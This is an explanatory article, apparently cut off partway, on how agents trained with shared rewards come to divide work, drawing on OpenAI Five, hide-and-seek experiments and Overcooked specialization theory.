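# How Teammates Trained on a Shared Reward Come to Divide Their Work

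## Teams, shared reward and the meaning of a role

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in the same environment. In its cooperative form, the whole team receives a single score, and every agent learns from it. Researchers have repeatedly seen such teams divide their work, with one agent mostly doing one job and a teammate mostly doing another, although nobody assigned them separate jobs.

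In *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable boxes. The hiders got a head start, which they could use to build a shelter, and often each brought their own box to the building site. If one hider brings the box on the left and another brings the box on the right, they may be dividing the labor, or they may just have happened to pick different boxes.

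Two hiders would often end up with different boxes by chance. If each picks a box at random, they pick different ones half the time when there are two boxes, two thirds of the time when there are three, and eight ninths of the time when there are nine. The game of Baker and colleagues has between three and nine movable boxes, so one clip of two hiders with different boxes is very weak evidence that they have divided the work. They would also tend to end up with different boxes if each went for the nearest one and they started far apart.

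In a *division of labor*, team members do different parts of a task that together complete it. To tell this from a coincidence, an observer would check that the two hiders' trips together produce a shelter, and that the split happens more often than it would if each hider chose without regard to the other. A *role* is a stable pattern of behavior that one team member shows and others do not. A hider that fetches boxes in one round and locks them in the next has taken part in a division of labor without having a role. An *emergent role* arises during learning or play without the designers assigning it. It is hard to check that a role was not assigned, because designers can assign one without writing it down.

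### One score for the whole team

The standard model of a cooperative game is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, which Amato (2024) sets out in detail in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. At each step the game is in some state *s*, and all agents choose an action at the same moment, each using only its own past observations and actions. The game then moves to a new state, gives each agent a new private observation, and produces one shared reward, R(*s*, **a**), where **a** is the list of all the agents' actions.

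*Shared reward* means that every member of the team receives the same reward, whoever earned it. The agents try to maximize the expected sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is a discount factor of at most 1 that can make later rewards count for less. In hide-and-seek, each hider gets +1 while all hiders are out of sight and −1 when a seeker sees any of them, and the seekers get the opposite. So the game is cooperative within a team and competitive between teams. The only other part of the reward is a penalty for leaving the play area. Agents are not rewarded for touching boxes or for dividing them among teammates.

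Reinforcement learning uses this score to train the agents. Each agent has a *policy*, usually a neural network, that converts what the agent has observed so far into probabilities for its next action. In REINFORCE, one of the oldest methods, the agents play a round, and the algorithm adds up the rewards that followed each action and adjusts the network's weights to make actions followed by high totals more probable.

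A shared reward gives every teammate the same total. If one hider builds the shelter while the other spins in a corner, both get +1, and the update makes spinning more probable too. *Credit assignment* is the problem of working out which member's actions caused a result that rewarded the whole team, and *QLLM* (2025) lists it among the central challenges of fully cooperative learning. Plain averaging over enough rounds solves the problem, because spinning turns out to make no difference to the score, but averaging is slow.

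A quicker way is to ask what the team would have scored otherwise. Amato describes *difference rewards*, which pay each agent the team's reward minus the reward that the team would have received without that agent. He also describes COMA, short for counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients, which estimates a similar comparison from a learned value function Q. Leaving out the agents' histories, the credit for agent *i*'s action is

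A_i = Q(a_i, a_others) − Σ π_i(a′) Q(a′, a_others)

The sum runs over every action a′ the agent could have taken, each weighted by the probability π_i(a′) that its policy gives to that action, with the teammates' actions held fixed.

If the two hiders need both boxes for their shelter, the value in this formula could be +1 when they fetch different boxes and −1 when they go for the same one. When the teammate goes left and the agent's own policy is still 50/50, the sum is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0, so the agent earns a credit of +1 for going right and −1 for going left. If the teammate goes right, the signs are reversed. A reward that doesn't specify roles can therefore still push learners toward complementary jobs.

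In *self-play*, copies of the learning system play as each other's teammates, opponents or both. *Parameter sharing* means that every team member uses the same network weights. Amato notes that parameter sharing is common in cooperative learning, partly because data from every agent can then update a single network. Baker and colleagues used both methods. When they gave each agent separate weights, they saw the same sequence of strategies, but the agents needed more experience to learn them.

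Self-play does not require shared weights. In *Predicting Multi-Agent Specialization via Task Parallelizability*, Mieczkowski, Mon-Williams and colleagues (2025) used it to train pairs of independent agents in Overcooked-AI, a simulated kitchen where two cooks make soup.

### Where a difference between teammates can come from

Two copies of one network that receive identical inputs produce identical action probabilities, so teammates can end up with different jobs only if something about them or their situation differs. *Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Pu and colleagues, 2025) sorts such differences into five kinds: what agents observe, how the environment changes them, how they change the environment, what they are rewarded for, and how their policies turn observations into actions. A shared reward rules out differences in reward. The other four kinds describe what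 differs, but asking where the difference came from helps more in judging whether a role is emergent.

If one hider in a hide-and-seek game can lock boxes and the other can only push them, their abilities already largely determine who does which job. Wang and Lawry (2026), in *On Symmetry for Characterizing Agent Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Systems*, give an exact test for such differences. Two agents have the same *structural type* if they can be swapped, with the states, actions and observations relabeled to match, so that their expected rewards also swap in every situation and for every policy the team could follow. Otherwise their types differ, which can happen even when they share one reward.

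The test does not work in reverse, because agents that behave differently under one particular policy may still be of the same type. These cases are the interesting ones because the rules of the game do not explain why the agents' jobs differ. A role that follows from an agent's body is mostly a feature of the task, even if the agent had to learn it.

This test can miss roles that designers assign through starting positions alone, because structural type does not depend on where the game starts. A hider that begins every round next to the boxes can have the same type as a teammate that begins far away. Wang and Lawry add a separate condition, that the swap must also leave the distribution of starting states unchanged, and anyone who calls a role emergent should probably require it.

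An **identity input** tells a copy of the network which team member it controls. Often it is just a number. Amato mentions that adding such an index can increase specialization among agents with shared weights, since the network can learn to do one thing as agent 1 and another as agent 2. A bare number doesn't specify a job, so the resulting role can still count as emergent. The pairing of numbers with jobs is also arbitrary, which matters when agents from separate training runs have to play together (cross-play).

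*Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* (2025) covers agents whose networks have the same architecture and whose observations differ in kind only by unit type, an input that describes the agent's body. Hiding an agent's own type hurt performance much less than hiding all type information. With all type information hidden, the win rate on one battle map fell to 0%. If the makeup of the team is fixed, an agent that sees its teammates' types can often infer its own, so hiding its own type does not necessarily remove that information.

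Agents with the same weights and no identity input can still behave differently because each has its own observations and memory. In Baker and colleagues' hide-and-seek experiments, the hiders share one policy, but each sees only what is in front of it and keeps its own memory. Random sampling adds to the differences, since two hiders in nearly identical positions may sample different first moves and have different memories from then on. Roles that arise this way during play can reasonably be called emergent, as long as the starting positions did not determine them.

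Two agents can have different roles but the same policy. Hu and colleagues count two agents' policies as different if the agents have different observations or actions available, or if they would act differently on the same observation. By that definition, two copies of one network with no input identifying the agent have the same policy, even while one builds a wall and the other stands guard.

Separate networks start from different random values or learn from different experience, so their weights can diverge. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) compares separate and shared weights in Cleanup, a game in which apples keep growing only if somebody cleans the river. Seven language-model agents each had their own adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the model. Without any role labels, three agents ate about 57 to 60 apples each, three ate none and cleaned,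 and one hardly moved. When all seven used one shared adapter, the differences between agents almost disappeared.

The same training method produced high reward but no coordination in an Overcooked kitchen, so separate weights seem to allow roles without guaranteeing them. Roles can emerge as the weights diverge in training, but if the designers trained each network on a different job beforehand, they assigned the roles themselves.

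When designers assign roles by instruction, the agents have no room to divide the work themselves. *A Taxonomy of Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) gives the example of a rescue team in which designers make one agent the leader, some explorers and others medics. A prompt that tells a language model it is the tester also assigns its role by instruction.

*ROMA* (2020), an early attempt to learn roles with deep reinforcement learning, falls somewhere in between. Its training method encourages agents to specialize in subtasks that the method itself detects. The content of the roles is emergent because the designers did not choose who does what. But they did build in the pressure to specialize, so results from this method cannot show that specialization would have appeared without it.

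### How to measure specialization

The team's score doesn't show who did what. *MEAL* (2025), a benchmark in which agents learn a series of cooperative tasks, measures success by soup deliveries, and a soup counts the same whichever agent fills which role. The agents kept delivering soup even as the way they cooperated changed. Researchers therefore need to count each agent's actions directly.

A common tool for this is the *Jensen-Shannon divergence* (JSD), which compares how often each agent performs each kind of action. Mieczkowski and colleagues use it with seven kinds of action, such as picking up onions or serving soup. For two agents it works like this:

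1. Count each agent's actions of each kind and divide by that agent's total. This gives two lists of shares, P₁ and P₂.
2. Average the two lists to get the team's mix, M.
3. For each agent, multiply each share by the base-2 logarithm of that share divided by the matching share in M, and add up the results.
4. Average the two sums.

In symbols, JSD = ½ Σ P₁ log₂(P₁/M) + ½ Σ P₂ log₂(P₂/M).

Suppose one hider spends 80% of its actions fetching boxes and 20% locking them, and the other does the reverse. The team's mix is 50/50. For the hider that mostly fetches, the sum is 0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.5), which is 0.542 − 0.264, or about 0.28. The other hider's sum is the same, so the divergence is also about 0.28. If one hider only fetched and the other only locked, each sum would be log₂(1/0.5) = 1, so the divergence would be 1. If both hiders had the same mix, the divergence would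 be 0.

An 80/20 split scores just over a quarter on this scale, though most people would probably call it fairly specialized. Mieczkowski and colleagues call a pair *specialists*, meaning that each does part of the team's task, if it scores 0.5 or higher, and *generalists*, meaning that each does all parts of it, if it scores lower. With two jobs and a mirror-image split, a pair has to reach about 89/11 to score 0.5. Scores for larger teams need an adjustment, because with base-2 logarithms three agents with fully separate jobs score about 1.58. *MEAL* avoids this by averaging the divergence over pairs of agents.

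The measure can also miss a division of work when teammates swap jobs. If one hider fetches for the first half of the round and locks for the second, while the other does the opposite, they divide the work completely at every moment. Over the whole round, though, both have a 50/50 mix, so the divergence is 0, as it would be for two generalists who never coordinated. Computing it separately for each half gives 1 both times. Shorter windows help only up to a point, because a handful of actions can differ by luck. If two identical agents each take a single action by coin flip, the divergence is 1 half of the time.

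Any reported score also depends partly on which actions the researchers count as separate jobs. The two hiders described at the beginning both spend their time fetching a box. They score 0 if "fetching a box" is one kind of action, but 1 if "fetching the left box" and "fetching the right box" are separate kinds, even though their behavior is the same.

Finally, the divergence compares how each agent splits its work among tasks and ignores how much work each does. If one agent fetches 99 boxes and its teammate locks one, they get the maximum score of 1, although the first did nearly all the work. *Emergent Specialization in Populations of Self-Supervised Collaborative Vision Experts* (2026) deals with the same problem in groups of image-processing networks, which have no shared reward but also raise the question of who handles what. It counts the network with the lowest error on each image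 as the expert for that image.

One score, normalized mutual information, measures *specialization*, or how closely the choice of expert follows the hidden category of the image. Another, *utilization*, measures how evenly the expert's job is spread over the group, from 0 when one network is always the expert to 1 when every network is the expert equally often. If we treat the 100 box jobs like images, the two hiders would score 1 for specialization but only about 0.08 for utilization.

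## What was seen in OpenAI Five and in hide-and-seek

The best-known examples of learned teamwork come from two game-playing systems of 2018 and 2019: OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, and the hide-and-seek experiment of Baker and colleagues. OpenAI (2019) retired OpenAI Five from competition in the same post that announced its win over the world champions. Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games*, treat it as a past landmark of the field, although they place the April 2019 win at The International 2018, where OpenAI Five lost both its games.

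The two systems are still useful because their designers described them in detail. For each thing that made teammates differ, we can ask whether the agents learned it or the designers built it in.

### Carries and supports

In the game Dota 2, two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a square map, and a team wins by destroying a particular building in the enemy base. Each player controls one character, called a hero, with its own abilities. Three paths, called lanes, connect the bases, and small computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march along them. Heroes become more powerful by collecting gold, which buys items, and experience, which improves abilities. They get both largely by killing creeps and enemy heroes.

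Gold is limited, and some heroes gain more from it than others, so human teams split it unevenly. A *carry* is a hero that becomes very strong once it owns expensive items, so its teammates leave it much of the gold. A *support* is a hero that is useful without much money. It protects the carry early in the game and usually buys the items that serve the whole team, such as wards, which reveal part of the map. A support gives up some of its own growth for the carry's and benefits from this only through the team's result. If agents trained on a team reward settled into carries and supports by themselves, that would be good evidence for emergent roles.

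OpenAI Five played Dota 2 well enough to make it worth asking how its agents divided their work. It beat OG, the reigning world champions, in two straight games. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) reports that it then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, counting abandoned games as wins. But several of the things that make a hero a carry or a support came from the designers.

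### What the designers supplied

OpenAI Five could play 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and every training game used teams drawn at random from those 17. Teammates always played different heroes, so they had different abilities. By Wang and Lawry's test, two such heroes would almost never have the same structural type, since swapping them would change the team's expected performance. Even if a network had learned only to play each hero sensibly, and nothing about teamwork, its teammates would still behave very differently.

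A match from August 2018 suggests that OpenAI Five's chance of winning depended heavily on the choice of heroes. OpenAI (2018) describes three games against five strong human players, four of whom had played professionally. The network had an output that estimated its chance of winning. At the start of a game, little varies except which heroes are on each team, so the first estimate is in effect a rating of the two line-ups. A search program used these ratings to pick heroes for the first two games. The estimates were 95% and 76.2%, and OpenAI Five won both. For the third game, the audience picked heroes meant to make it lose. The estimate was 2.9%, and it lost. The same network played all three games on the same day, so the drop in its estimate came from the heroes. However, this is only one loss, and the estimates came from the system itself.

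Random line-ups also make fixed roles harder to learn, because the network plays a new combination of heroes in almost every game and no seat in the team always has the same job. If the same hero took most of the gold with some teammates and very little with others, its abilities alone could not explain its role. Berner and colleagues do not report a comparison that would test this.

A script bought items for OpenAI Five's heroes, following a fixed schedule for each hero. Another schedule set the order in which the hero improved its abilities. In training, the designers varied the items by randomly deleting some and inserting others, which they sampled from what human players usually buy for that hero. This was the only part of the system that relied on data from human games. The acknowledgements thank a player for "Dota 2 guides and builds", a build being a list of what a hero should buy.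 Human players write these lists with a role in mind, so a support's list differs from a carry's. The item schedules therefore probably gave OpenAI Five's heroes some of the human division of labor before each game began.

**Shared items.** The most direct link to supports is a prediction of each hero's wealth. A small extra network takes the main network's memory as input and predicts the hero's *net worth rank*, its place from 1 to 5 among the five teammates in total resources collected by the end of the game. The script uses this prediction to decide which heroes buy shared items such as wards. Berner and colleagues explain that the rule copies human play, where the heroes that end up poorest traditionally buy these items.

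This role is partly learned and partly assigned. The network's play determines which hero ends up poor, but a rule that people wrote makes the poor hero buy for the team. A hero that bought all the wards game after game would be following that rule. The designers also blocked the prediction's learning signal from reaching the main network, so training the prediction did not influence how the heroes played. The main network controlled ward placement, so that part of a support's job could at least have been learned.

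**Lanes.** The designers also intervened in where heroes went. At one stage of the project, all five heroes learned to stay together in a single lane and fight any opponent they met. This worked well in the short run, but the team missed the gold and experience in the other two lanes. Berner and colleagues call this a large local minimum, which means that small changes to the strategy made things worse even though a very different strategy would have done better. For example, a hero that left the group would probably have died.

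The designers responded with *lane assignments*. At the start of each training game, the program assigned every hero to a random subset of the lanes and took away 0.15 reward for every second the hero spent outside them. A hero lost about as much reward for seven seconds in the wrong lane as for dying, which carried a penalty of 1. The lane penalty ended at a randomly chosen time in the game, according to a post on the system as it stood in June 2018 (OpenAI, 2018). The assignments pushed the team to spread out, so at least that much of the division of labor came from the designers. Because the assignments were random, they didn't turn any particular hero into a carry or a support.

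Berner and colleagues later compared training with and without lane assignments, found little benefit from them, and concluded that the assignments may not have been necessary. The comparison measured skill, so it does not show whether heroes learn to spread out without the penalty. A team trained without it could have become equally skilled either by spreading out unprompted or by getting better at fighting as a group of five.

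Human players tend to assign heroes to different areas of the map and only reassign them occasionally, while the finished OpenAI Five moved heroes back and forth much more often. If a role is a stable pattern of behavior, roles based on territory were weaker in OpenAI Five than in the human teams it beat.

### Five copies of one network

Five copies of one network controlled the five heroes. The network had about 159 million weights, most of them in a *long short-term memory* (LSTM), a layer that carries information from one moment to the next. The copies had identical weights, but each had its own memory. Their observations were also nearly identical, because Dota 2 players can see whatever their teammates see. Only a small share of the roughly 16,000 input values differed between copies, including the distances to other units, the nearby terrain and the hero's own previous action.

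OpenAI Five's designers gave each copy of the network a list of numbers describing the hero it controls, so that the copies could act differently. The network computes the list from what it observes about that hero, which makes the list more informative than an index such as "agent 3". If two copies traded these lists and their memories, they would trade jobs as well, because any roles OpenAI Five had belonged to the heroes rather than to particular copies.

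The copies also exchanged some information, through a layer that Berner and colleagues call the *cross-hero pool*. It works like this:

1. Each copy turns its observations into a long list of numbers.
2. For every position in the first quarter of that list, the layer compares the values from all five copies and keeps the largest.
3. All five copies continue with that largest value. The other three quarters of the list stay private.

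If the values at one position are 0.1, 0.7, −0.2, 0.3 and 0, all five copies continue with 0.7. This is meant to let each copy react to inputs that only a teammate has. A hero's previous action is one of those inputs, so the pool could in principle give the other copies information about what a teammate just did.

OpenAI wrote in June 2018 that the heroes' networks had no explicit communication channel. That post describes an earlier version of the system than the paper does, and the pool is also different from a channel in which agents choose what to send. Even so, the final system was closer to one player with five bodies than to five players who have to guess what the others see. It is unclear how much the pool mattered. Berner and colleagues did not test the system without the inputs that differ between heroes, and they think the system may never have needed them.

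The five agents in OpenAI Five had an easier coordination problem than the hiders of Baker and colleagues, who each see only what is in front of them. A division of labor among the hiders would therefore be more impressive.

### Team spirit

OpenAI Five's heroes shared only part of their reward, and the shared portion changed during training. Every hero received 5 points for winning, but a game takes about 20,000 moves, so the designers also rewarded smaller achievements that human players generally consider good. Each hero individually received 0.006 points for each unit of gold and 0.002 for each unit of experience, and lost 1 when it died. Rewards for winning or destroying enemy buildings went to the whole team.

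A number called *team spirit* determined how much of their own earnings the heroes shared. Writing it as *t*, each hero received

r = (1 − t) × own + t × team mean

where "own" is what the hero earned itself and "team mean" is the average of what all five earned. The program also subtracted the enemy team's average reward, so that one side's gain was the other side's loss. Suppose that one hero earns 1 and its four teammates earn nothing, which makes the team mean 0.2. Leaving the enemy's rewards aside, the payments are:

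| Team spirit *t* | Hero that earned 1 | Each of the other four |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.06 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The five rewards in each row add up to 1, so team spirit changes only how the reward is divided. Only the last row meets the definition of a shared reward, because every teammate must receive the same reward.

Team spirit (t) affects how hard it is for a support to emerge. Say a support and a carry are standing next to 100 gold, which is worth 0.6 in reward. If the support takes it, the support receives (1 − t) × 0.6 + t × 0.12. If it leaves the gold to the carry, it receives only t × 0.12. It therefore gives up (1 − t) × 0.6, which is 0.42 at a team spirit of 0.3, 0.12 at 0.8 and zero at 1. Leaving the gold can still be worthwhile at lower values, because a richer carry helps the team destroy buildings and win, which rewards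 everyone. But the lower the team spirit, the larger that later benefit has to be before an agent learns to leave the gold.

Berner and colleagues raised team spirit from 0.3 to 1.0 while training OpenAI Five. The June 2018 post gives the range as 0 to 1, perhaps because it describes an earlier run. The training run for the version that beat OG began on June 30, five days after the post came out.

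OpenAI Five's training started with low team spirit because of credit assignment. When team spirit is low, the hero that did something useful gets most of the reward, so its network can more easily learn which actions earned it. Once heroes can fight, it becomes more important that they fight for the team.

To test this, Berner and colleagues trained agents with different fixed values of team spirit. They rated skill on a scale where random play scores 0 and a lead of about 8.3 points means winning 80% of games. Agents with no team spirit learned fastest up to a rating of about 125, but by ratings of 150 and 175 the best value was 0.5. The experiment covers only early training, since a hand-written bot that can beat beginners is rated around 105 and the version that beat OG was rated 254. Berner and colleagues hypothesize that full sharing works best later in training.

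Another result suggests that a team can play very well without sharing its rewards equally. After retiring OpenAI Five, OpenAI trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch. The designers raised its team spirit from 0.3 to 0.8 and stopped before the planned increase to 1.0 because Rerun had already surpassed OpenAI Five. Rerun beat the final version of OpenAI Five in over 98% of games. The strongest Dota 2 agent OpenAI described therefore never trained on a fully shared reward. At 0.8, a hero that earned a reward still received more than twice as much of it as each teammate.

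### Whether carries and supports appeared

OpenAI never measured how OpenAI Five's agents divided their work. Berner and colleagues call the system's playing style "difficult to analyze rigorously" and add that their hand-designed rewards probably influenced it. They instead summarize how human players described it.

In June 2018, OpenAI listed several ways in which the system departed from how people played at the time. One was that it gave support heroes "lots of early experience and gold", even though supports usually don't take priority for resources. OpenAI thought that this let the team's damage peak sooner and helped it win fights. By the time of the paper, this had changed. As the agents improved, they began to concentrate resources on their strongest heroes, as human players commonly do.

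The rise in team spirit may explain why the heroes learned to leave gold to stronger teammates, since it reduced the reward they lost by doing so, but its effect is hard to isolate because the designers changed many other things over the same period. They doubled the size of the memory layer, added heroes and items, and moved to new versions of the game. They also lengthened the horizon, which is roughly how far ahead the agents count future rewards, from 60 seconds to 840. An agent that mostly counts rewards from the next minute has little reason to help a carry whose strength will bring rewards only half an hour later.

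The early strategy may also have made carries less useful. Berner and colleagues report that OpenAI Five at first preferred large group fights to building up resources for later, and could win in under 20 minutes if it got ahead early. A team trying to win that quickly does better with five moderately strong heroes now than with one very strong hero later. If so, giving gold to supports made sense, and human-style roles would have been a mistake.

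Even the later observation, that resources ended up with the strongest heroes, doesn't require any hero to act as a support. Strong heroes kill more creeps and enemies, so they would collect more gold even if every hero took whatever it could. To find out whether teammates were giving up gold, researchers would need to count how often a weaker hero left nearby gold that it could have taken for a stronger hero to collect.

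The word "support" adds to the confusion because OpenAI's post uses it as players do, for heroes that people normally play in that role. When the post reports that OpenAI Five gave gold to its supports, it compares how the system treated those heroes with how people usually treat them. This doesn't show whether any hero acted as a support in OpenAI Five's own play.

The post also quotes the commentator Blitz, who felt he was watching "five selfless players". The teamwork impressed an expert, but selflessness is not the same as dividing the work. Five selfless players can all do the same things, and the carry can be quite selfish on a team with rigid roles.

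There is better evidence for short-lived divisions of labor. Berner and colleagues compared the replay of the first game against OG with the network's predictions of its heroes' actions. They found that all five heroes joined several of the attacks on enemy buildings, and that in a few cases one or two were busy elsewhere on the map while the others attacked. The comparison shows heroes doing different things at the same moment, but not the same hero staying away repeatedly, as a role would require.

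Recording each hero's share of the team's gold in every game would have helped answer the question. If the five shares were usually close to 20%, the team had no carry in the economic sense. If one hero usually had 35% and another 8%, one could check whether the same heroes had those shares in every line-up. OpenAI published replays of its matches, so people could still do this for the games against OG. But two games with two line-ups are too few to separate a hero's role from its abilities, and the thousands of training games would have been much more useful.

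### Hide-and-seek

Hide-and-seek lacks most of the structure that OpenAI's designers supplied in Dota 2. All hiders have the same body and the same actions. No script chooses their equipment, nobody assigns them to an area, and each hider gets the same reward of +1 or −1 from the start of training. The hiders also share their weights, so only chance and differences in what they observe and remember can make them behave differently.

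Each round begins with a preparation phase in which the seekers can't move. Hiders can grab boxes and ramps, drag them around and lock them in place, and only their own team can then unlock them. Seekers can do the same once the phase ends. In training, the two sides went through six stages of strategy:

1. Seekers chased, and hiders ran away.
2. Hiders built shelters by moving boxes together or against walls and locking them.
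3. Seekers moved ramps up to the shelters and used them to get over the walls.
4. Hiders moved the ramps out of the way and locked them during the preparation phase.
5. Seekers climbed from a locked ramp onto a box and rode the box to the shelter, which the researchers call box surfing.
6. Hiders locked all the boxes before building their shelter, so that seekers had nothing to ride.

OpenAI wrote in its post on the experiment that it had not known its environment supported some of these strategies, which is good evidence that the designers didn't write them in. But this evidence is about whole teams, and a team can adopt a new strategy while all its members do the same job.

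Still, the later stages should make a division of labor more attractive. In the second stage, the hiders only have to build a shelter before the seekers can move. By the fourth, they also have to deal with the ramps in the same amount of time. By the sixth, they have to lock every box, including those they don't need. One hider working alone would struggle to finish all this.

Baker and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that hiders do divide the work. One is the observation that hiders often each bring their own box to the building site, which the previous section discussed. The other is a count of locked boxes. Teams of two hiders lock 25% more boxes than a lone hider, and teams of three lock 36% more. Taking the lone hider's count as 1, this gives:

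| Hiders | Boxes locked by the team | Boxes per hider | Added by the last hider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | |
| 2 | 1.25 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1.36 | 0.45 | 0.11 |

At first glance, adding hiders helps little. If time were the only limit, two hiders who split the boxes perfectly would lock twice as many as one, and three would lock three times as many. Instead, each member of a pair locks 37.5% fewer boxes than a hider working alone, and each member of a trio locks about 55% fewer.

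However, the number of boxes also limits the gain. Suppose a game has six boxes and a lone hider locks 4.4 of them on average. Two hiders would then lock 5.5 and three would lock all six, so a 36% gain would be the largest possible. Whether the gains are disappointing or nearly perfect depends on how many boxes a lone hider locks, which can't be worked out from the percentages alone.

Even if the gains are close to the maximum, they may not come from coordination, because hiders with no division of labor could produce similar gains. Suppose each hider has a 73% chance of getting to any given box in time, regardless of what the others do. A lone hider locks 73% of the boxes. Two hiders both miss a box 0.27 × 0.27 = 7.3% of the time, so they lock 92.7%, which is 27% more than the lone hider. Three hiders miss only 2% of the boxes and lock 34% more than the lone hider. Both increases are within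 two percentage points of what Baker and colleagues found. I don't know of a reason to think that the real hiders behaved like this, and a lone hider may well have locked a quite different share.

The same figures would also fit strict specialization. A lone hider has to deal with the ramps as well as the boxes. If a second hider did nothing but move ramps, the first would have more time for boxes, and the team could lock 25% more of them even though only one hider locked any. Counting boxes would then understate how much the hiders had divided the work, because it would leave out the work on the ramps.

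Baker and colleagues never showed that one particular hider handled the ramps. They tracked the six stages by measuring how far boxes and ramps moved and how many ended up locked. These measurements would be the same whether one hider moved both ramps or two hiders moved one each. Clips in which one hider drags a ramp away while another works on the shelter do show a division of labor in that round, but a ramp specialist would have to handle the ramps more often than chance predicts. If each of two ramps went to either of two hiders at random, a given hider would handle both in a quarter of rounds, and one hider or the other would do so in half.

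A hider could also hardly remain the ramp specialist across rounds, because no permanent trait distinguishes one hider from another. Any ramp role would have to come from the situation, for example because the hider that starts closest to the ramp goes for it. One hider could keep the role for a whole round and another could take it in the next, so researchers would need to look for it in each round separately.

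### What observation can establish

Watching a system play is a good way to find out what is possible. One trained team that surfs on boxes is enough to show that seekers can learn to do it. Similarly, OpenAI Five shows that copies of one network can do different things at the same time when they receive different inputs.

The five heroes that clustered in one lane are a counterexample to the claim that self-play with team rewards always leads agents to split up. They clustered so much that the designers wrote a penalty to stop them.

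It is much harder to learn from observation why agents behave as they do than how they behave. In Dota 2, a hero's abilities, its shopping list, the lane penalty and the learned policy all affect how it plays, and a replay shows only their combined effect. To separate them, researchers have to change one thing and keep the rest fixed. OpenAI did this for lane assignments and for team spirit, but in both cases it measured the effect on skill. If someone had also recorded what each hero did, the same runs could have shown how these changes affected roles.

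The number of training runs also matters. If a team can divide its work in several equally good ways, each run may settle on a different one, so a single run can't show which features would appear every time. OpenAI Five was one ten-month run, and Rerun was a second. Baker and colleagues could train their system repeatedly because it needed less compute.

People who know a game tend to describe agents in familiar terms. A Dota 2 player sees some agents as supports, and someone who has built a shelter with a friend sees two hiders sharing the work. These descriptions may be right, but they are guesses until someone counts what each agent does.

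In the lane episode, the five heroes in one lane gave up the gold in the other two, but they were hard to beat in a fight. We can't tell from replays when splitting up is the better strategy. Whether a team should have specialists at all depends on the task.

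## Theory: when a team does better with specialists

Two recent theories try to predict, from a description of the task, whether a team should have specialists. Mieczkowski and colleagues base their prediction on how much generalists would get in each other's way. Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025) base theirs on how the team's reward depends on the way agents spread their effort (*When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026). Both theories describe what an ideal team would do. A learning team may fall short of that, so both groups also trained agents.

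### Amdahl's law in a kitchen

Two cooks who each make whole soups should serve twice as many as one cook, unless they have to queue. Mieczkowski and colleagues estimate the loss from queuing by adapting a formula from computing.

*Amdahl's law* dates from 1967 and gives the speed-up of a program when only part of it can run on several processors at once. Suppose a program takes 100 seconds, and several processors can share 90 seconds of that work. Ten processors cut the 90 seconds to 9, but the other 10 seconds remain, so the program takes 19 seconds and runs about 5.3 times as fast instead of ten times. In symbols, the speed-up is 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s), where f is the share of the work that can run in parallel and s is how many times faster that share gets.

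Mieczkowski and colleagues divide a task into any number of subtasks. For each one, they use three quantities:

- f, the share of the total time that the subtask takes up
- B, the subtask's *bottleneck*, which is how many agents can do it at the same time
- s, the speed-up from adding the last member to a team of N agents, which is min(N, B) / min(N − 1, B)

*Task parallelizability* is then S = 1 / Σ (f/s), with the sum running over all subtasks. For two cooks, s is 2 when both can do the subtask at once and 1 when only one can. Here is a kitchen with four equally long subtasks, one pot and one serving counter:

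| Subtask | Share f | Places B | Speed-up s | f/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch an onion | 0.25 | 2 | 2 | 0.125 |
| Use the pot | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Fetch a bowl | 0.25 | 2 | 2 | 0.125 |
| Serve | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |

The last column adds up to 0.75, so S is 1 / 0.75, or about 1.33. With a second pot and a second counter, every s would be 2, the column would add up to 0.5, and S would be 2.

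The 1.33 is the time one cook needs divided by the time two cooks need. If each subtask takes 5 seconds, a lone cook needs 40 seconds for two soups. Two cooks who go through the stages together need 30 seconds: 5 for the onions, 10 at the only pot, 5 for the bowls and 10 at the only counter.

S measures the speed-up from adding the last agent, so it shrinks as teams grow. Even with unlimited room, it falls from 1.5 with three cooks to 1.11 with ten. If a subtask has room for only two cooks, a third adds no speed-up.

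A low S favors specialists because they can avoid the queue. If one cook always uses the pot and the counter while the other fetches onions and bowls, they never need the same place. Each has 10 seconds of work per soup, so once they get going they serve a soup every 10 seconds, twice as fast as a lone cook, ignoring the time it takes to hand things over. This speedup depends on an even split. If one specialist had three of the four subtasks, that cook would need 15 seconds per soup, and the pair would be only 1.33 times as fast as a lone cook, the same as the generalists.

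However, the formula underestimates how well generalists would do in this kitchen. If the second cook waits 5 seconds for the pot once, the two cooks stay out of step and never again need the same place at the same time. They then serve two soups every 20 seconds, as fast as the specialists. Mieczkowski and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out generalists who switch roles, as well as cases where specialists and generalists do equally well. They attribute this to Amdahl's law, which assumes that subtasks happen one after another.

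The case for specialists is stronger in narrow spaces. If the only route from the onions to the pot is a corridor one cook wide, two generalists block each other on every trip, and better timing can't fully solve the problem. Specialists can stand at either end and pass onions over the counter.

### Three experiments in Overcooked

Mieczkowski and colleagues tested the formula on their pairs of Overcooked cooks. They estimated each subtask's duration from the walking distance between workstations and counted cooking as 10 time steps. They also measured how narrow each kitchen was by how many of its routes depend on the same few squares.

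During the first quarter of training, the designers gave each cook extra individual reward for useful actions, such as putting an onion in the pot or serving a soup, and gradually reduced this reward to zero. The extra reward helped the agents learn parts of the recipe, but both cooks earned it for the same list of actions, so it did not specify who should do what.

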